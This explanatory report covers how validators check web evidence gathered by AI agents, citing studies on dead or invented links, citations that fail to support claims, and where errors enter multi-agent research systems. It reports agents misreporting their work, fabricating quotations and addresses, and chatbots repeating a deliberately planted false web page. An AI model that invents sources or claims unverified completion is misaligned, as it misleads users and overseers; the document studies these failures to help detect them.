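# Checking the evidence that AI agents gather from the web

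## What is agent-gathered evidence, and what does checking it involve?

Agent-gathered evidence is material that an AI agent collects from the web to support a claim or to show that it has finished a task. An AI agent is a program built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that chooses its own next step, such as querying a search engine, opening a page, filling in a form, taking a screenshot or writing up the result. The write-up goes to a person who did not watch the browsing, or to another program that acts on it. Checking the evidence means finding out afterwards, usually without repeating the whole search, whether it is strong enough to support what the write-up claims.

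### From a search to an action

Suppose an office wants to buy a year of software through a reseller, and someone asks an agent whether the vendor gives refunds. The agent searches, and one result includes the words "full refund within 30 days". It opens the vendor's terms page, where the full sentence offers that refund on annual plans "bought directly from us". The agent saves the page's text and a screenshot, then writes, "The vendor refunds annual plans in full within 30 days," with the page's address underneath.

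A second agent compares this sentence with the stored page. It should send the sentence back, because it omits the condition about direct purchase and this office is buying through a reseller. If the agent approves the sentence, the office manager, or a purchasing program with a spending limit, authorises the order.

The agent that searches and browses is the collector, the agent that tests the evidence against the claim is the validator, and whoever authorises the order is the approver. One program can fill several of these roles, and a validator can have several parts. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator called Sauron, in which an investigator proposes claims, a separate verifier checks each claim against its original source, and a finalizer accepts a verdict only if the checked claims support it. Approval is a separate decision.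 *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents, has a verifier that checks whether the evidence meets the conditions and a separate "commit gate" that checks whether that verdict has authority to change the current version of the task. In the office, even if the evidence fully supported the claim about the refund policy, the approver would still have to decide whether the software is worth buying.

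### What each form of evidence records

| Form | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The location that the collector gives for its source | What the page contained when the collector opened it |
| Snippet | A short extract, shown by a search engine or cut out by an agent | Conditions and exceptions elsewhere on the page |
| Page text | The words that the site delivered at one moment | The layout, and any later change |
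| Screenshot | The visible part of a screen at one moment | Whatever lay outside the frame |
| Trace | The machine's own record of the tools the agent called and what they returned | Whether an attempted change took lasting effect |
| Reading of the state | The condition of the website, file or database after the agent has finished | How it came to be so |

A web address alone is weak evidence because the page may change before a validator checks it. *Pramana* (2026), a proposed format for claims that agents pass to one another, therefore attaches a verbatim excerpt and the retrieval time to the address of every cited source.

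The trace and the state provide different evidence. In an example from Sanayei and colleagues, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The run has 51 recorded events, but the agent replies only that it has updated the report. The validator can read the state to check whether the stored savings goal is $20,000. It needs the trace to check whether the agent consulted the right bank account before reporting a total, because the finished report doesn't show the order of steps. To check the Amazon total, the validator must compare the state with the trace. The saved report lists $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved lists $1,832.48.

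Outsiders often can't read an agent's trace because its developers haven't released it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research, most of them in computing. It found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run.

### Record, support and truth

"Did you check the source?" combines three separate questions: whether the record is an accurate copy of what the page showed, whether the record supports the claim, and whether the claim is true.

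A source supports a claim when a careful reader of the source alone would accept the whole claim, including its dates, amounts and conditions. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by putting "According to this source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm the result. The claim must first make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until it is expanded to say that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release date then supports the claim, even if it never states his age. The test therefore allows modest inference, but has no sharp limit on how much. For example, a source that gives the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films supports a claim about the trilogy's total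 running time only for a reader who knows that the trilogy consists of those three. The test deliberately doesn't cover whether the claim is true or how good the source is.

Each of the three can fail while the other two hold. If the terms page never loads and the collector writes a quotation from memory that happens to match the vendor's real policy, the claim is true and the quotation supports it, but the record is made up. If the stored text is faithful but covers only monthly plans, with the annual terms on another page, the claim may still be true, but this record does not support it. If the vendor has stopped giving refunds but never updated the page, an exact copy of the page supports a false claim.

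In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article about a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) says the article contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", and Aftermath, another news site, noted that the quotations did not appear in the blog post the article linked to. The record was false, and so was the claim that Shambaugh had said those words, and opening the link would have exposed both errors.

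Failures of support tend to be smaller and harder to spot. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives an example in which a source stated that a woman could receive 15 years in prison. A model using that source wrote that she "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years". The arrest date may be right, but nothing in the source passage supports it, so the sentence as a whole fails the check for support.

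A claim can match its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, writing for the BBC, spent 20 minutes on an article for his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a contest that does not exist. Chatbots were repeating the claim within a day, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026). A reprint of part of his piece in the Namibian Sun (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude did not accept the claim, and that other chatbots seemed to give the page more weight after he added a line denying that it was satire. A validator with a capture (a stored copy) of that page would have found the record accurate and the claim fully supported. It would have needed evidence from outside the page to reject the claim.

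### Attested and asserted evidence

When the agent also does things on the web, such as cancelling a subscription, the validator must separate what happened from the agent's account of it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a validator for agents that operate computers, labels every piece of evidence as attested or asserted. Attested evidence is an observation of the system's state, such as a file the validator reads, a database query or a screenshot taken after the action. Asserted evidence is the agent's own statement of what it did or meant to do. This includes a completion message and also a screenshot taken just before a click, because that screenshot shows what the agent intended to do. The validator can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can never mark a requirement as met on that evidence alone.

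Under the rules that follow from the labels, a validator with access to the machine needs only one attested reading of something stored, such as a saved file, to confirm a requirement. But it needs two separate refutations that agree before it counts the requirement as unmet. Otherwise the requirement stays unknown, and the validator can abstain by returning "cannot tell" instead of pass or fail.

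Other designs make a similar distinction. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes validators for agent tasks, treats a comparison of states before and after the task as decisive wherever one is possible, so dialogue cannot overturn it. Under a judging prompt in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), the judge must treat an agent's claim that eight tests are passing as unverified until rerunning them, and must be equally distrustful of any claim that an expert has already reviewed the work.

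The trace needs some care because it mixes the agent's commentary with the machine's log of each call and its result. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) ties every claim about what happened to one logged call. It also specifies in advance whether each requirement can be checked from the log or only from the delivered state, since a logged call to a "save" function proves only that the agent tried to save. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) lists the confusions to watch for: planned with executed, attempted with succeeded, read with modified, and claimed verification with actual verification.

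For a web claim, the text that the browsing tool returned is attested evidence of what the page contained, and the collector's summary of that text is asserted. Neither label shows whether the claim is true. The text of Germain's page would have been attested evidence of the best quality, even though what the page said was false.

### Two errors with unstable names

A validator makes a false acceptance when it passes a claim or task that should have failed, and a false rejection when it fails one that should have passed. Many papers use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but they disagree on which outcome is positive.

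Papers use "false positive" for opposite errors. Sun and colleagues use it for a failed run that the validator accepted, and report a rate of 7.7% on a set of Android tasks. In *HALLMARK*, a benchmark of tools that look for fabricated references, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) use it for a genuine reference that the tool flagged, and report a rate of 5.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini detected only 47.6% of the fabricated references, so its false acceptance rate was about 52%. The meaning of "precision" also varies. Sanayei and colleagues take the failed requirement as their positive class, so their precision is the share of rejections that were right, whereas in *VeriCUA* it is the share of acceptances that were right. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), on legal citations, calls false acceptance "false entailment" and reports two rates for it. The models in that study passed 4.3%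 of claims that the court decision contradicted and 15.4% of claims that the decision did not address.

Abstentions also make the figures harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues count them as failures in the headline numbers, Kim and colleagues exclude the language models' "uncertain" verdicts, and Sauron marks whatever it could not resolve in time as unmet.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges, or a validator and the reference labels, agree beyond what chance would produce. If p is the share of cases on which they agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each says yes, then kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. The correction matters most when nearly all claims are sound, because a validator that accepts everything then agrees with most of the labels but has a kappa of 0.

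### Why most rejections can be mistaken

Suppose a validator wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones. It checks 1,000 claims, of which 300 are unsupported. It rejects 270 of the unsupported claims and accepts 30. Of the 700 sound claims, it accepts 560 and rejects 140. Now suppose the same validator, with the same error rates, checks 1,000 claims from a better collector, of which only 50 are unsupported.

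| | 300 unsupported | 50 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claims accepted | 590 | 765 |
| Unsupported claims among the accepted | 30 (5%) | 5 (under 1%) |
| Claims rejected | 410 | 235 |
| Sound claims among the rejected | 140 (34%) | 190 (81%) |
| Agreement with the correct labels | 83% | 80.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The validator is no worse than before, but four in five of its rejections are now mistakes. With these error rates, a rejection is more likely wrong than right when fewer than about 18% of claims are unsupported.

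Measurements show the same pattern. Mulakkayala and colleagues ran a validator over 6,921 claims, of which human annotators had marked 1,206 as unsupported. It flagged 2,584 claims, and 1,549 of those (60%) were ones the annotators had not marked. The claims came from answers that an earlier detector had picked out as suspect, so a larger share were unsupported than in ordinary output. The 60% is a rough figure because claims were matched to annotations only approximately. A laxer threshold removed 451 of the mistaken flags but let 83 more unsupported claims through. Kim and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the references a conference would realistically see are fabricated. At that rate, one in every six to ten flags from the best independent tools is a real fabrication, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive tools.

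Most rejected claims are therefore sound, and the sound share rises as the collector improves. In the second column of the table, a reviewer opens 235 files to find 45 bad claims. Discarding every rejected claim without review would lose a fifth of the sound claims. Mulakkayala and colleagues saw a similar problem when they let a program edit flagged answers automatically. It also altered 83.5% of the flagged answers that the annotators had found clean. A rejection works better as a request to check the claim again, and the reviewer needs the passage and the reason for the rejection along with the verdict.

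The number of rejected claims also doesn't measure the collector's error rate. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that the unsupported share of the same outputs rose from about 3% under a lenient validator to between 14% and 18% under a strict one, and much of the rise was false rejection. If both of the validator's error rates are known, the true number of unsupported claims can be calculated from the rejections. In the example, it is the number of rejections minus 200 (20% of 1,000), divided by 0.7 (1 minus the two error rates), so 410 rejections give 300 unsupported claims, and 235 give 50. Finding those error rates takes a sample of accepted claims as well as rejected ones, because a reviewer who checks only the rejections won't see the 30 unsupported claims that were accepted.

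## How often do cited web pages fail to support the claim, and where does the error enter?

Published failure rates range from about 6% of cited claims to more than 60%, depending on the system and on what the study counts as a failure. A citation can fail because the link doesn't open, the page is about something else, or the page covers the right subject but doesn't support the claim. Most of the measurements are of deep research agents, which search many times and then write a long report with citations.

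### Addresses that don't open

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 23,269 web addresses from reports that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had written for DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. They counted an address as dead if the connection failed or timed out, or if the server returned any error except 403 ("forbidden"), which often means that a site is turning away automated visitors. They then looked up every dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed an address as invented if the archive held no copy from any date, and otherwise took the page to have existed and gone offline.

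Between 5% and 18% of each system's addresses were dead, and between 3% and 13% looked invented. Google's deep research agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 addresses per task, of which 18.5% were dead and 13.3% looked invented. OpenAI's gave 41 per task, of which 10.1% were dead, mostly real pages that had gone offline, and 3.5% looked invented. Rao and colleagues report that these two agents together invented a larger share of their addresses (10.7%) than the other eight systems, which answer after a single round of searching (4.8%). But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the addresses behind the 10.7% figure, and OpenAI's did better than the single-search average.

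Rao and colleagues suggest that a system with a search engine can cite a page that never existed because the model sometimes writes an address from memory, or blends patterns from several addresses it has retrieved. They could not look inside the systems to confirm this. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's single-search models had an archived copy, which fits this explanation, but the samples were small, with fewer than 40 dead links per model.

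About 8% of 168,021 web addresses from three newer models were dead. The models were answering ExpertQA, a set of expert-written questions in 32 fields. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. The addresses came from the results that each provider's search tool returned, not from the text of the answers, so they are better evidence about outdated search indexes and unreachable sites than about models inventing addresses.

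### Is the invented share a minimum?

Rao and colleagues call their invented shares conservative lower bounds. Their evidence doesn't establish that, because the method can err in both directions.

Checking addresses against a web archive misses an invented address that happens to match something stored there, such as an error page, and wrongly counts a real page as invented if it went offline before the archive copied it. The paper acknowledges the second problem but lists it among the reasons for thinking the figure too low.

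Some addresses that counted as dead were probably alive, too. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to reopen 600 ExpertQA addresses that had returned ambiguous responses. Of the 110 that had first returned "too many requests", 99% were live. Of the 65 that had failed to connect, 52% were live or merely blocked. The main study treated both kinds of response as dead, except for Reddit pages in ExpertQA, which it counted as live. Rao and colleagues also cite the exclusion of "forbidden" responses in support of the lower bound, but only 0.3% of those pages were dead, so excluding them missed almost no dead pages.

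The size of the overcount of invented addresses depends on how much of the web the archive covers. For Google's agent, 5.2% of addresses were dead but archived. If the archive held copies of 80% of the real pages that later went offline, another 1.3% of addresses would be real but never archived, and the invented share would drop from 13.3% to 12.0%. OpenAI's share would drop from 3.5% to just under 2%. At 50% coverage, Google's share would be about 8% and OpenAI's would fall to zero. The finding that Google's agent invented many addresses is therefore fairly secure, but the low figures for other systems could be much too high. The range of 3% to 13% is an estimate, and the true values could be higher or lower.

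A validator that can read the trace can check a cited address more directly, because the trace lists every address that the search and browsing tools returned. If the cited address isn't on that list, the collector didn't get it from this search, even if the archive has a copy of the page.

### What a link checker repairs

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a short program that a collector can call while it writes. It requests the page at a given address and returns one of four labels: "live" if the page opens, "dead" if the request gives a "not found" error but the archive has a copy, "likely hallucinated" if it gives the same error and the archive has no copy, and "unknown" for any other response.

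Three models answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions and used the program to check and replace their citations over several rounds. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Those final figures include only confirmed failures. Between 10% and 20% of the addresses the models proposed came back "unknown" because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. In the browser audit, 11% of such addresses were dead. If the same rate applied here, another 1% to 2% of links would be dead, which is more than the confirmed share.

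The checker also helps only if something acts on its warnings. In an earlier trial, a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the checker and then proposed the flagged addresses again. Of its final links, 7.5% were still not live, and 48 invented addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. A workflow could avoid this by deleting flagged addresses automatically instead of leaving the decision to the model.

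A live link shows only that some page exists at that address today, and that page may never have supported the claim.

### Working links, unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), from the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, directly tested whether cited pages support the claims attached to them. Fourteen models wrote cited answers to research questions drawn from a pool of 130. A program split each answer into sentences, matched them to their citations and fetched the cited pages. It then scored each sentence-citation pair on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether the page supported the specific facts. A language model made the last two judgments.

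| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the claims citing them only 39% to 77% of the time. For the three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, that range was 24% to 51%, and most of their attempts produced no properly cited answer.

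A person who clicks each link and skims the page for the right subject would accept nearly all of GPT-5.4's citations, but the judge found that fewer than half supported their claims. Checking that a link works and that the page is on topic is therefore a poor substitute for checking that the page supports the claim.

Several features of the scoring lower the support figure. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't contain the fact, or if the judge's verdict was uncertain. The program also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Suppose the report from the office example in the previous section read, "The vendor has sold software since 2009. It refunds annual plans within 30 days," with one link at the end. The program would test both sentences against the refund page, and the first would fail even though the link may have been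 meant only for the second.

How much of each page the judge read also matters. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, before judging whether it was on topic. They don't mention a cut for the factual check, and say only that it used the retrieved source content. If they did cut pages there too, the judge would have counted any fact past the cut as absent, and some of the reported failures would be artefacts of the method.

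The team reviewed 50 to 100 of the factual judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it. They don't report how often the reviewers agreed with the judge, so readers can't correct the result for its false rejections. The 39% to 77% range is best read as the share of citations that pass a strict validator, and a careful human reader could well accept more.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and page visits) a model could make before writing its answer.

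| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. The models kept finding suitable pages but got worse at reporting what was on them.

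Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has gathered many passages mixes up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but a model that searches more may also write a longer report, make more specific claims, or put more sentences in front of each citation. Any of these would lower the score under their rules, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects from overload.

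The samples may also have been small. Claude's scores at 10 calls (92.3% for working links, 92.3% for relevance and 74.4% for support) match 36, 36 and 29 out of 39. With 39 claims, the margin of error on the support score would be about 14 percentage points. GPT-5.4's 62-point drop is too large to be due to chance in samples of that size. Claude's 22-point decline is less certain, although its scores fall at almost every step.

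The result gives someone setting up a collector a reason not to treat more searches as a sign of better evidence. A report built on 150 tool calls may need more checking per claim than one built on ten.

### Why other studies report higher scores

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results for older models. Its procedure extracts every cited statement, merges duplicates, fetches the page's text and asks a language model whether the text gives enough evidence for the statement. By this measure, OpenAI's deep research agent scored 78%, Google's 81%, Grok's 84% and Perplexity's 90%. Two Claude models with web search reached 94%. Later papers tend to quote a range of 78% to 94%, which omits the lowest scores, 39% and 49%, from two of Perplexity's Sonar reasoning models.

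Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. Du and colleagues score only statements that their extraction step paired with a citation, while Onweller and colleagues also apply each citation to earlier sentences. "Enough evidence" is also a looser standard than support for every number, date and assertion. Du and colleagues do not mention truncating web pages. Their human study tested how well the benchmark's quality scores matched expert opinion but did not test the citation judge, so the error rate of the higher figures is unknown.

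Dead links also complicate the comparison. For Google's agent, Rao and colleagues found that 18.5% of addresses were dead, and Du and colleagues found that 18.6% of citations were unsupported. If Du's judge counted pages it couldn't open as failures, dead links might account for most of the failures. If it skipped those pages, a reader who clicked every link would find support for only about two thirds of the claims (81.4% of the 81.5% that open). Some of the links may also have died between the two studies.

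Definitions don't explain everything, however. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran two other research agents on the DeepResearch Bench tasks and found citation scores of only 47% and 41% on the benchmark's own measure. The first agent, which ran on GPT-5, scored 53.6 for overall report quality, higher than any system in Du and colleagues' comparison, so a good report can evidently have poor citations.

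The effect of the definition is clearest when one study applies two measures to the same system. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI-Q, an open-source research agent from Nvidia. AI-Q scored 87.6% on citation precision, which assesses the citations a report gives, and 64.5% on citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that have one which supports them. Recall is lower because a claim with no citation counts as a failure. On *DREAM* (2026), another benchmark, two open-source agents scored only 4.8 and 1.0 out of 100 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely attached claims to sources. One of them still scored 58 for factuality.

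*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark that Perplexity built from anonymised requests to its own research agent, grades reports against rubrics, which are lists of requirements written for each task. According to Rao and colleagues, the best system earned 65% of the rubric credit for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The 65% score doesn't mean that 35% of the claims lacked support.

| Study | What the score counts | Result |
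|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Cited statements for which the page gives enough evidence | 74–94% for 14 systems, 39% and 49% for two |
| Yu and colleagues | The same measure, on two other agents | 47% and 41% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of sentence and citation in which the page supports the facts | 39–77% for 11 commercial models |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Claims needing a citation that have a supporting one | 59%, 29% and 7% for three agents |
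| *DRACO* | Credit under a rubric for citation quality | 65% for the best system |

Comparisons of such figures have to allow for differences in settings, model versions and definitions, as *DRBench Pro* (2026) also cautions. To get a base rate for the calculation at the end of the previous section, an office would have to check a sample of its own collector's claims under its own definition of support, because the table doesn't supply one.

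The scores also can't be carried over to later models. The newest models in these comparisons, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, came out before mid-2026, and newer models don't always do better. In Onweller and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5 on factual support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

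A score for the finished report doesn't show how an unsupported claim got there. Many collectors are teams of agents, each running on its own model. A searcher condenses web pages into snippets and summaries, a researcher turns these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. A fact or its citation can be lost at each handover.

Hirsch and colleagues set out to find where this happens in AI-Q and two other open-source systems, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 the three held the top places among open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard. The method compares each sentence an agent writes with the material that this agent received, and assumes that the material was correct. An agent therefore isn't blamed for an error it inherited. GPT-5 mini makes the judgments, in this order:

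1. It looks for passages in the agent's inputs that support the sentence. If they support it only in part, or there are none, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It discards passages that had no citation. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If these no longer support it, the sentence has insufficient citations.

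A sentence that passes all four steps is correct. The test for snippets copied word for word from a page is simpler. It checks whether the full page supports the snippet or the agent has cut context that changes its meaning.

| Error type | Example from the three systems' reports and notes |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The orchestrator cites a Japanese survey on food safety and adds points that its inputs didn't contain |
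| Uncited input | The orchestrator repeats a statement about a type of trading model from a researcher's note that had no source |
| Uncited output | The orchestrator paraphrases Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and drops the link that the researcher had supplied |
| Insufficient citations | The researcher writes that PwC's $1 billion AI investment is about 0.5% of annual fee income, but cites only a press release that lacks the percentage |

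These errors can all look like a claim that its citation doesn't support if the validator has only the finished report, but they need different repairs. In the Berkshire and PwC cases, the right source was already among the agent's inputs, so someone only has to restore the link. A hallucinated claim has no source in the inputs, so the collector has to search again or delete the claim, even though it may be true. In the food safety case, for example, the cited page did discuss some of the points the orchestrator had added, perhaps because the model's training had covered the subject.

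### Which agents make the mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues ran the test on 20 DeepResearch Bench tasks, with up to ten sentences per agent for each task. The table gives the share of sampled sentences or snippets with a mistake of any type.

| Role | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
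| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, who drafts chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handle one document at a time make the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarize each page separately. AI-Q uses a summary from Tavily, an outside search service, that covers the top three results at once, and its mistake rate is far higher. The short answer that some search tools print above their results also merges several pages, so a validator may have reason to trust it less.

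The quality of the underlying model also matters. TrajectoryKit uses one small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every role, and most of its mistakes at each stage are hallucinations. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator runs on a stronger model than the agents below it and mostly makes citation mistakes. Hallucinations account for 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher and 31% of those by its orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues note that they didn't swap models between roles, so they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the role.

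To check the automatic judge, two people independently labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q as one of the four error types, "correct" or "needs no citation", and a third person settled disagreements. The first two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. The judge matched the settled labels on 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. With so few sentences, the true match rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 63% to 86%, and nobody ran the same check on the other two systems. The large differences in the table, such as 3.8% against 70.8%, would still hold if the judge were wrong on a quarter of sentences, but small ones might not.

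### Which mistakes reach the report

Much of what a researcher writes is left out of the final report, so Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors backwards. For each sentence in the report that its citations failed to support, they ran the test on the agent that wrote it. If that agent had made a mistake, they stopped. Otherwise they ran the test on the agent that had written the supporting passages, and continued until they found a mistake or reached an original web page. They took the pages from the systems' logs instead of fetching them again, and ignored any cited address that the system had never retrieved.

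In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose at the orchestrator, 14.8% at the researcher and 0.4% at the searcher. In MS-Agent, 52.6% arose at the orchestrator and the rest at the reporter. In TrajectoryKit, all of the errors arose at the orchestrator.

This seems to conflict with the previous table, where AI-Q's researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator. One reason is that the orchestrator doesn't use all of the researcher's notes. Another is that the method works backward from the end and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and misses the invented figure. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors where the orchestrator was the last agent to make a mistake, and some of those claims may already have been faulty when they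 reached it.

The types of error differ between systems as sharply as the locations do. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, compared with 11% of MS-Agent's and 95% of TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the reporter's internal note numbers instead of web addresses, so readers had no link to open. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached precise statistics to sources that didn't contain them. A validator would do well to check numbers first in reports from small models, and missing or misdirected links first in reports from stronger models.

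This kind of tracing goes back only as far as the pages the system retrieved, so it can't detect evidence that the collector failed to read. To study that earlier stage, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 review complete traces of agents searching for specific facts. On 100 tasks from BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, an agent running on GPT-5 mini failed 20 because it relied on search snippets without opening the pages. A second model, MiroThinker-30B, failed 17 for the same reason. Sites also blocked MiroThinker's automated access in 392 of its 4,666 steps, and when a page won't open, the collector may have only the snippet.

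### Two repairs

Based on their findings, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 English tasks. Copied snippets had the lowest mistake rate and the researcher's notes had the highest, so the first change replaced the notes given to the orchestrator with the original snippets from the pages the notes cited. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without a citation.

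| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points and left report quality almost unchanged. The standard errors on the recall figures are between 3 and 4 points, so the gains could be partly chance. The 6.5-point rise in precision from the snippets is somewhat more reliable. After the added instruction, the orchestrator's share of the remaining errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researcher's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%.

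Even with either change, about 30% of the claims that needed a citation still lacked one that supported them.

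## How can a validator see the page that the agent saw?

Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through research agents using the web pages in the systems' own logs. A validator without those logs has to open the cited address again and may get a different page from the one the collector read. To judge the collector fairly, the validator needs a capture from the original visit, or enough dated copies to work out what the page contained then.

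### Why one address can return different pages

Publishers edit and delete pages, so a validator that visits later may find a changed page or none at all. Even two visits in the same minute can show different content. A shop may set its prices by the visitor's country. A logged-in subscriber sees a whole article where other visitors see two paragraphs and a payment form. In an A/B test, a site randomly assigns visitors to two versions of a page to find out which sells more, usually without labelling either one.

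Many sites also treat programs differently from people. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a simple program that downloads a page without running its scripts. Sites refused the program for 21.5% of the pages. For 60.2% they returned status code 200, which signals success, but about a fifth of those responses lacked the page's main content. Instead, the program received a bot check, a notice that the site doesn't serve its country, an empty frame that scripts would have filled, or an error page with the wrong code. That fraction is rough because a language model labeled the responses and all the visits came from one location.

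A validator that mistakes a bot check for the page will conclude that the page doesn't support the claim. Zhang found that a few quick tests catch most such responses. They flag a response if it has fewer than 930 characters of text, if the site has redirected the visitor to its home page, or if the text resembles what the site returns for a made-up address. In a reviewed sample, these tests found 79% of the unusable pages and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. The validator can then retry with a full browser, although Zhang's browser got a "success" response from only 43.5% of the pages that had refused the simple program. If the retry fails, the validator should abstain. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule in *EverydayBench*, a benchmark of everyday web tasks, where a page that won't open leaves the claim unverified, not false.

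The collector's tool may also discard part of a page before the model reads it. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools that AI vendors supply for searching and fetching pages. OpenAI's tool downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files but rejected their contents. The tool from xAI, which makes the Grok models, read only the first half megabyte of a long page, without warning. The OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic tools all failed to read text that scripts insert. A person checking in a browser may therefore see a price that never reached the collector.

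### How old is the page that the tool returns?

AI search tools keep copies of the pages they fetch and reuse them for later questions. To measure this, Chen and colleagues put pages containing unguessable codes on their own servers and logged every request. They asked a service for one code, and later for a different code on the same page. If the second answer was right and the log contained no new request, the service had reused its stored copy.

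They then edited pages to see how long the old version persisted. Every 45 minutes for about three days, they also asked each service for the current value of public counters that only rise, such as the number of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain. The gap between the answer and the true value gives the age of the copy.

| Vendor | Typical lag on the counters | When answers reflected an edit to a test page |
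|---|---|---|
| Google | Almost none | – |
| OpenAI | About 1 hour | From about 30 minutes |
| xAI | About 8 hours | After a day or more |
| Anthropic | About 11 hours | After a day or more |

Even after OpenAI's tool had fetched the edited page, about 60% of its answers still gave the old content. A new request in the trace therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer reflects the current page.

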